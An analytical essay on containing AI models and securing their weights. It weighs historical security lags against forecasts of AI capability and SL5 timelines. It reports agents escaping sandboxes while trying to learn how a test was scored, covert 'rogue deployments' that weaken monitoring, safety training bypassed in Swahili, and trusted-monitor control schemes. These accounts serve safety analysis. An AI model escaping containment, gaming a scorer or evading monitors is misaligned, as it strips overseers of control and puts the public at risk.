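A way to stop a model is only useful if it works in an emergency. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch failed in the September escape. Retraining can also change a model's behaviour less than it appears to. Ladish described models that had learned to refuse harmful requests but would answer the same requests in Swahili, because their safety training had not covered that language. Those models dated from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may generalise better,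 but a developer still can't assume that a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in an unfamiliar situation.

AI can also do security work that people find too tedious. Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (Shlegeris, 2024) lists some possibilities. An AI could check every command an employee types and hold back a dangerous one until a colleague has reviewed it. It could carry out sensitive tasks on request, so employees no longer need powerful permissions themselves. It could also investigate far more alerts than people have time for.

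It could also write the long lists of exact permissions each program needs. A tool called SELinux already enforces such lists, but Shlegeris says hardly anyone outside the military uses it because it is so annoying to set up.

The same methods work when the suspect is a model and a more trusted AI monitors it. Shlegeris wrote that AI companies were not planning such measures but might adopt them quickly once they had powerful AI. This was a good forecast, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had put automated monitors on their riskier runs by late 2026. He was "very unsure" how much the methods would reduce the overall risk, and he assumed that the monitoring AI was not trying to undermine security. A suspect model may be able to trick the monitor, but it has to succeed on its first attempt, because a company that catches one attempt can remove the model.

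### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Schneier predicted in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (May 2026) that AI would help attackers more in the short term and defenders more in the long term. Finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing one, and many systems never get patches. But he expects that developers will eventually use AI to remove flaws before releasing a product.

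*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) is less optimistic, because current defensive tools can find weaknesses but are poor at predicting how an attack will unfold. It argues that defenders need hacking agents of their own. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of hacking skills, so building such agents carries some of the danger it is meant to reduce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the balance between attack and defence as an open question.

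Mosk has the best data so far. He compared 13 large American companies that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology companies, which could not get it. By this comparison, the companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers who had specialised in the 13 companies' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Searching for flaws with AI may therefore have also helped companies without access to the model.

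The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure also fell, by 0.9 percentage points from a starting rate of 1.4%. It fell because disclosures rose while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, which was a reasonable fear. They don't show that successful attacks became rarer, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

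Unlike the companies in Mosk's study, a team trying to contain a model controls the machines it needs to patch. It can install a fix the same day or shut down a vulnerable service until a fix exists. This should make AI more useful for defending a research cluster than for defending the public's computers.

### Whether training is an adversary

Some AI researchers think comparisons with computer security are misleading. Security specialists assume an opponent who studies each defence and looks for a gap. The training process is not an opponent, since it only adjusts a model's weights to improve the score. If the model learns to cheat, the developer can change the task. On this view, the habits of computer security make alignment look harder than it is, and large models have become much better at inferring what people want from incomplete instructions.

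The usual reply is that training can produce an adversary even if it isn't one itself. Training searches a huge range of possible models for one that scores well, and a model with unwanted aims might score very well. Such a model can study its developer's defences as a human attacker would. People who make the original objection generally accept this, and mainly disagree with their critics about how often training would produce such a model.

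The July attack makes this disagreement less important for containment. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored, but they searched for security flaws as persistently as a hired hacker would. Sandbox designers should therefore assume the model is an opponent, even if training usually produces well-meaning models. The objection works better against the argument that leaky sandboxes show nobody can train a trustworthy model.

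### Lessons from nuclear secrets and nuclear plants

The Manhattan Project took security seriously from early on. American physicists began withholding papers on uranium in 1940, and the project's leaders gave the Army control in 1942, partly because they thought it could best enforce secrecy. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, workers were supposed to learn only what their own jobs required, and agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers to watch suspects. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that the project still had more than 1,500 leak investigations and about 100 cases of suspected espionage.

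The most damaging spies in the Manhattan Project worked for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The project's agents did not learn of them until after the war. An official history from 1944, quoted in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014), maintained that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. A historian interviewed in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* counts three known spies at Los Alamos. The best known, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on secrets until his arrest in early 1950.

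General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount", even in decisions about security. In 1943 he cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos although a counterintelligence officer suspected that Oppenheimer still had communist ties. Secrecy also slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard claimed that limiting what scientists could share with each other had delayed the bomb by 18 months.

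The Manhattan Project started carefully and still had a serious security failure, so early habits may not reveal much about later ones. High Modernism's *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* concludes that AI companies will have to do much better, because the Soviet Union had its own bomb four years after the United States. The closest parallel to AI containment is Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy who had access to secrets because the project needed his work. A useful model has access for the same reason, but an AI company can test a model far more thoroughly than the Army could have tested Fuchs.

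Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, audited safety in high-risk systems, such as those in nuclear plants, before auditing security at dozens of technology companies. She told Booth that the two industries have very different ideas of what is safe. Nuclear plants often use an air gap, physically cutting a system off from the internet. OpenAI's test environment could reach a service for downloading software, so in her view it was never truly sealed. She also called sandboxes in general "notoriously insecure".

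OpenAI's later move to offline training supports Khlaaf's criticism by suggesting that much stricter isolation was possible all along. But a nuclear plant's design changes slowly, and its control systems can work without the internet. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to argue for a model's safety as rigorously as engineers do for a reactor's. This argument is convenient for OpenAI but probably true, and it is also a reason for wider safety margins. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, wants stronger containment but told Booth that people should prepare for a world where even the best practices aren't good enough.

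### What carries over from computing

The lessons about people and money carry over best, because they apply whether the attacker is a person or a model. Companies still underinvest in security when outsiders bear the harm, staff need the authority to stop dangerous work, and removing a whole class of faults works better than patching the latest one.

The long delays in securing computers apply only partly to containing AI, because an AI company doesn't have to wait for millions of customers. But Google took years to redesign even its own network without interrupting its employees' work, and AI companies will face the same difficulty wherever containment interferes with research.

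The security industry's eventual successes are the least reliable guide to how AI will be handled. Ladish describes a "security waterline" that has risen over time. His family's Windows computer used to catch viruses, but automatic updates and better operating systems have made that much rarer. But the top state hackers have kept up, and he thinks they can still break into almost anything they choose. Cost limits how often they do it. An exploit for a previously unknown flaw in Chrome might cost a million dollars to develop, and Google will fix the flaw if it notices an attack.

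Computer security therefore improved mostly against weaker attackers. A model that can find new flaws has less need to use them sparingly, so containing it is more like keeping out a leading intelligence service than stopping the worms of 2001. The historical estimate of an even chance of lasting improvement looks too low for simple precautions, such as checking that a test machine is offline, which OpenAI and Anthropic adopted within months. It looks too high for containing the most capable models, because the computing industry has never reliably kept out attackers that skilled.

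## Whether improvement would come in time

A company can learn from its failures and still learn too late. Improvement comes in time if:

$$t_{\text{shock}} + d_{\text{decide}} + d_{\text{build}} < t_{\text{deadline}}$$

- *t*<sub>shock</sub> is the date of an effective shock, one that makes organisations change their practice.
- *d*<sub>decide</sub> is the time until somebody with authority orders the change.
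- *d*<sub>build</sub> is the time it then takes to build the remedy and bring it into general use.
- *t*<sub>deadline</sub> is the first date on which a failure could do damage that nobody could undo.

July 2026 is the obvious candidate for the date of the shock, but people can only tell in hindsight whether a shock was effective. The ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000 looked like one too, but Microsoft's reform came only after Code Red, which struck 14 months later. The July attack was a failure of containment, so it gave companies little new reason to worry about spies stealing weights. The shock that makes them take theft seriously may still be to come.

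The time to decide is fairly well known. It was a few months in the older cases and a few weeks at OpenAI and Anthropic. The time to build ranges from weeks to more than seven years. The deadline is by far the least certain of the four, because it depends on how capable models become and how much people could still do after something went wrong.

Missing the deadline by a few months is much better than missing it by a few years. A failure between the deadline and the remedy would be irreversible, but it isn't certain to happen, and the total risk grows with the delay. Suppose the deadline is January 2029, and the chance of an irreversible failure is 1% a month (an invented number) from then until the remedy arrives. If the remedy arrives in August 2029, the total risk over those seven months is about 7%. If it arrives in July 2031, the total risk over 30 months is about 26%.

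### Counting from July 2026

| Change | Time from the shock | Same time counted from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First new controls announced by OpenAI and Anthropic | 4 to 5 weeks | August 2026 |
| OpenAI's offline training | About 3 months | October 2026 |
| Code Red to the release of Service Pack 2 | 37 months | August 2029 |
| Snowden to encryption of half of page loads | 43 months | February 2030 |
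| Code Red to Service Pack 2 on most Windows XP machines | About 48 months | July 2030 |
| Intrusion at Google to its new access system on most devices | 47 to 90 months | June 2030 to January 2034 |
| Five years of work on SL5 | 60 months | July 2031 |

The AI companies were quick partly because they were changing things on their own computers. A company can rewrite a rule, close a network connection or add a monitor there without asking anybody outside. If the change breaks something, the company can undo it the next day, so managers don't need to be certain before they approve it.

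Deeper changes depend on other people and often have to happen in order. A company can't install a secure chip until a chipmaker has designed one, or move its research into a secure building until someone has built it. Even though Google controlled its own network, it needed years to find out what was on it. So we can infer little from OpenAI's three months about how long it would take to protect weights from a leading intelligence service. They do suggest that simple mistakes, which caused most of the containment failures of 2026, can be fixed well before any plausible deadline.

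### How long SL5 would take

In the conclusion of its 2024 report, RAND gave no date for SL5 and wrote only that some of the efforts "may require years to implement". The five-year figure comes from a talk that February by Jeffrey Ladish, who understood RAND's work to suggest that some of the necessary research could take that long. He said he didn't know enough to say whether this was true, and he hoped somebody would prove it wrong.

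Counting the five years from July 2026 is a little unfair, because the work began earlier and without a shock to prompt it. The five years would end in early 2029 if counted from the date of the talk, or in March 2030 if counted from March 2025, when the Security Level 5 Task Force started.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said in the May conference talk *Security* (2025) that it wanted American companies to be able to deploy SL5 within three years. She thought the world needed it in one to two years and was probably "about three years late". In March 2026 the task force published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. It sets a target of 2028 or 2029, when a company would be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. The target, which was always a goal rather than a forecast, may therefore have slipped slightly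 in ten months.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States would be "years away" from protecting its AI systems against hostile states even if its security depended on it. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national programme, with full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. If the programme began in January 2027, it would end between January 2029 and January 2030. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thinks that reaching Security Level 5 in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive.

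These estimates aren't independent, since many of the people who made them talk to each other. They point to a date between 2029 and 2031 if companies and governments push hard, and give no date otherwise.

### What the draft standard leaves unbuilt

Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections to defend against an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Within it, the weights sit in smaller "enclaves" that run only approved code, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Staff would have to carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted disks. Training one model across several data centres might become impossible or involve delivering disks every day.

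Several parts of this design do not exist yet:

- **Chips.** An AI chip should be able to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around it. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chipmakers do not design against physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so AI companies have to make their requests while the chips are still being designed.
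- **Staff checks.** It is unclear whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without the government's help.
- **Training data.** An attacker could hide harmful material in the data a model learns from. Nobody can reliably detect this when the attacker is skilled, and the draft calls for research without assuming that it will succeed.
- **Links between sites.** Experts disagree about whether any long-distance connection can withstand a leading state, even with several layers of encryption.

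The most important gap for containment is that this version includes no measures designed specifically for a misaligned model. Thiergart and colleagues expect a lot of overlap between measures against spies and measures against such a model, which is plausible because a network with no way out would obstruct both. But OpenAI's agents did much of their damage inside the company's own network, and an enclave would not necessarily stop agents from leaving each other messages.

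Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what the field most needs. Their list includes tamper-resistant hardware for model weights and a study of how models might attack the systems that run them. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell this kind of help, including Irregular, but their list is more believable because it largely agrees with the draft's account of what is missing.

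### Forecasts of the deadline

Nobody forecasts the deadline directly, so it has to be estimated from forecasts of AI capability. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, will arrive before 2028, Digg reported. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expects AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The draft SL5 standard cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and is mainly meant to protect a company at about that stage. If both dates hold, SL5 will be available around when it is needed or somewhat later.

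The deadline for improvement only loosely matches the arrival of AGI. People could still switch off a human-level model that could run only in a few known data centres. But a model could be a superb hacker long before it matched people at everything else.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, wrote in Planned Obsolescence in August that frontier agents would probably be capable within six months, or by about February 2027, of setting up a covert and lasting "rogue deployment" inside an AI company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines the term as a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR, where Cotra works, had studied the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that the models could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.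 It expected this to change substantially within months.

Cotra described a slower process rather than predicting a takeover by February 2027. In her account, hidden agents recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain influence as people hand over more of the company's work to AI. By the time anybody noticed, governments and armies might depend on the same systems. The deadline would pass without an obvious event, and the danger would only be starting, because staff could still find the agents and remove them.

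The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, pointed out that the public evidence does not rule out that OpenAI's agents had already set up something lasting after 12 July, though he doubted they had. Cotra made her forecast before OpenAI moved its training offline and before its monitors caught the September escape within 15 minutes. Those changes should make a hidden deployment harder to start, but her forecast was mainly about what models would be able to do.

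Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect a slower path. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

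Their argument is strongest against the later steps of Cotra's story, which need governments and armies to adopt AI widely. It is weaker against the early steps, because AI companies adopt their own models almost immediately and hacking is a task where a model can check whether it has succeeded. In the latest International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically. The leaders of AI companies have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, but they have also seen models that outsiders haven't. It would be unwise to rely on either the fast or the slow forecasts being wrong.

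### AI 2027 compared with events

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, includes a *Security Forecast* that rates separately how well a company protects its weights and its algorithmic secrets. In the scenario, the fictional leading company is at about SL2 in early 2026 and working towards SL3, still far from being able to protect against states. China steals the weights of the company's best model in February 2027, and the US government then becomes more involved in the company's security.

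The predicted security level was about right, since SL2 to SL3 still seems a reasonable guess for the leading companies. This was not difficult to predict, because it mostly meant assuming that companies would stay where they were. Rating the security of weights and secrets separately also looks wise, since the companies seem to have protected their weights much better than their secrets. The predicted theft is not publicly known to have happened, but its predicted date has not passed yet.

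The forecasters were less accurate about which failure would come first. In their story, researchers conclude in January 2027 that the leading model could probably survive on its own if it escaped, but it does not escape. In reality, models broke out of test environments during 2026. The shock of the attack on Hugging Face that July probably improved containment sooner than the scenario would suggest, but did little to change the incentive to prevent theft.

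### Combining the estimates

Both sides of the test are uncertain, so it helps to use probabilities. Suppose there is a 25% chance that fairly quick fixes are enough and are in place by the end of 2027, a 50% chance that adequate security takes until August 2029, and a 25% chance that it takes until July 2031. The table compares someone who expects fast AI progress with someone who expects slow progress. All the numbers are invented.

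| | Deadline passed by end of 2027 | By August 2029 | By July 2031 | Chance that security is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 25% | 60% | 75% | 55% |
| Slow progress | 2% | 8% | 15% | 8% |

For the first person, the last figure is:

$$0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.55$$

These two people agree about how quickly companies improve their security, but one thinks the improvement is nearly seven times as likely to come too late. Much of the dispute about careless AI companies may therefore be about AI progress. If companies were certain to finish improving their security by the end of 2027, the chance of being late would fall for both people, to 25% for the first and 2% for the second.

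The calculation treats the deadline and the time needed to improve security as independent, but they are not. Faster AI progress brings the deadline closer, but it could also speed up security work and raise the standard that security has to meet.

### A standard that keeps rising

A sandbox that contains one model may not contain the next. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

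Over 37 months, the time between Code Red and Service Pack 2, the length of the hacking tasks models can do would grow about 25-fold if it doubled every eight months, and about 230-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI warns that its curve describes past results and is not a prediction, and nobody should expect it to hold exactly for three years. But even if it holds for only one year, models will be able to do hacking tasks almost six times as long.

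Attackers will use similar models. The cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in a joint statement, reported by CyberScoop, that they expected advanced AI hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year. A criminal group with such a model might be as dangerous as a state's hackers were in 2024. A company that took the measures listed for SL3 in 2024 might then no longer be safe from the criminals that SL3 was meant to stop.

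A simple model shows what this does to the timing. Suppose that securing today's models would take *W* months of work, and that each month of AI progress adds *g* months of further work. The total time is then:

$$\frac{W}{1 - g}$$

With *W* = 37 and *g* = 0.25, the work takes about 49 months and ends in August 2030. With *g* = 0.5, it takes 74 months and ends in September 2032. If *g* is 1 or more, the company never catches up. The older technologies also faced improving attackers, so their lags already include some of this effect, but it was probably smaller for them.

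Thiergart believes that no system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, and that strong containment can only provide time to find something better. If she is right, *g* eventually exceeds 1 and containment alone would never pass the test. Developers would need to make the models trustworthy before *g* exceeds 1.

### Failures that people survive

Learning from failure works only if people survive the failures. Microsoft went through two worms before the Gates memo and two more before Service Pack 2. Suppose AI companies also need four serious failures to learn, and that each has a 1% chance of being irreversible. The chance of getting through all four is about 96%. But if models become more dangerous between failures, so that the chances are 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, it is:

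$$0.99 \times 0.97 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \approx 0.60$$

The numbers are invented, but they show why a company that needs four failures to improve is much better off having them all early, while its models are weak. How much a company learns from each failure also matters. If OpenAI and Anthropic need only one more failure where Microsoft needed two or three, they avoid the most dangerous ones.

The July attack was a fairly good failure to learn from, because it alarmed people and did little lasting damage, but that was partly luck. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the agents could have chosen a bank or a hospital with weaker security, and that companies have already trained far more capable systems.

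Future failures may also be harder to notice, and a failure that nobody notices can't prompt anyone to work on a remedy. For this reason, Cotra fears that the July attack was the last clear warning. The agents in that attack were trying to fool an automated scorer, but she thinks they could easily have tried to fool people.

Companies can rely less on real failures by staging their own, as OpenAI does when it has its models attack their training environment. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' logins. The agencies would have to reveal some of their best methods to the companies, but a staged theft can be as embarrassing as a real one without the company losing its weights.

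Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The dilemma is less severe for the parts of SL5 that take years. A company can order better chips or plan a secure building before it knows exactly when it will need them, and if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected, the company will mostly have lost money.

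### Whether AI could speed up the work

AI might shorten the time it takes to build better security. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI assistance already makes coding about twice as fast, and that the extra speed doubles every five months. If that trend continued for a year, coding would be about six times as fast as without AI.

Suppose SL5 takes 60 months, and half of that is software work that AI makes six times as fast from the start. The total becomes:

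$$30 + \frac{30}{6} = 35 \text{ months}$$

Counting from July 2026, SL5 would then arrive in June 2029 instead of July 2031. Infinitely fast programmers would save only another five months, because people would still have to construct buildings, manufacture chips and vet staff. If companies do these jobs at the same time as the software work, the saving may be close to zero, since SL5 can't arrive until the slowest job is finished.

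This is why Stein-Perlman suggests that companies start with the security work AI won't speed up much, and with work that lets AI do more later. This is good advice, but it asks companies to spend money first on the projects that will take longest to bring benefits. The same AI labour also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. A company that uses most of it for that research could bring forward the deadline for better security by more than it speeds up the security work.

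### Whether a slowdown could buy time

The other option is to slow AI development so that security has more time to improve. In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow development, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Nearly 1,400 people signed, according to Platformer, including Legg, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

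The letter asks for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this distinction one of the letter's key choices. It probably helped attract senior signatories, who could sign without agreeing to stop anything. Investors complained that the leading companies wanted regulation to protect their own position. A slowdown would also cost those companies a great deal of money, though the suspicion is reasonable about companies in general.

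The later a slowdown in AI progress began, the sharper it would have to be for SL5 to arrive in time. Suppose that at the present pace the deadline is December 2028, and that SL5 arrives in July 2031. If the slowdown started in December 2026, 24 months of progress would have to last 55 months, which is about 44% of the present speed. If it started a year later, 12 months of progress would have to last 43 months, or 28% of the present speed. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total, covered only some of its work and did not bind its competitors.

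A company that slows down alone mostly loses ground, so the signatories want a way to verify that every company is following the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). Developing a way to verify this would also take time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that most verification methods would need years of research. One of the more promising is a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what it is doing. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. If work began in January 2027, the processor might be ready by the end of 2028, but it would still have to be installed.

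Physical inspections could start at once. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think such access can often substitute for missing technology, though governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. Counting chips also doesn't reveal what they are computing, and a cheater could spread one training run across many small sites.

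An agreement that covered only American companies would be quicker. According to Fortune, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026 over export controls, so it can act fast. But slowing only American companies would help their Chinese competitors catch up, which is the usual objection to a pause.

In September, state legislators requested a safety pact meant to let companies coordinate the pace of development themselves. They wrote in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that such initiatives were "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe. That claim is too strong if progress is slow, because ordinary improvements might then arrive in time. It is much more reasonable if Hassabis and Legg are right, since none of the estimates for SL5 leaves much time before their dates.

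A slowdown is meant to allow time to improve security, but it also depends on that security. Scher and Thiergart list protecting the weights among the measures that need to start early, because a country or company outside the agreement could steal the best model and continue developing it. A slowdown that began before the weights were secure could still help, but it would also give thieves more time to steal them.
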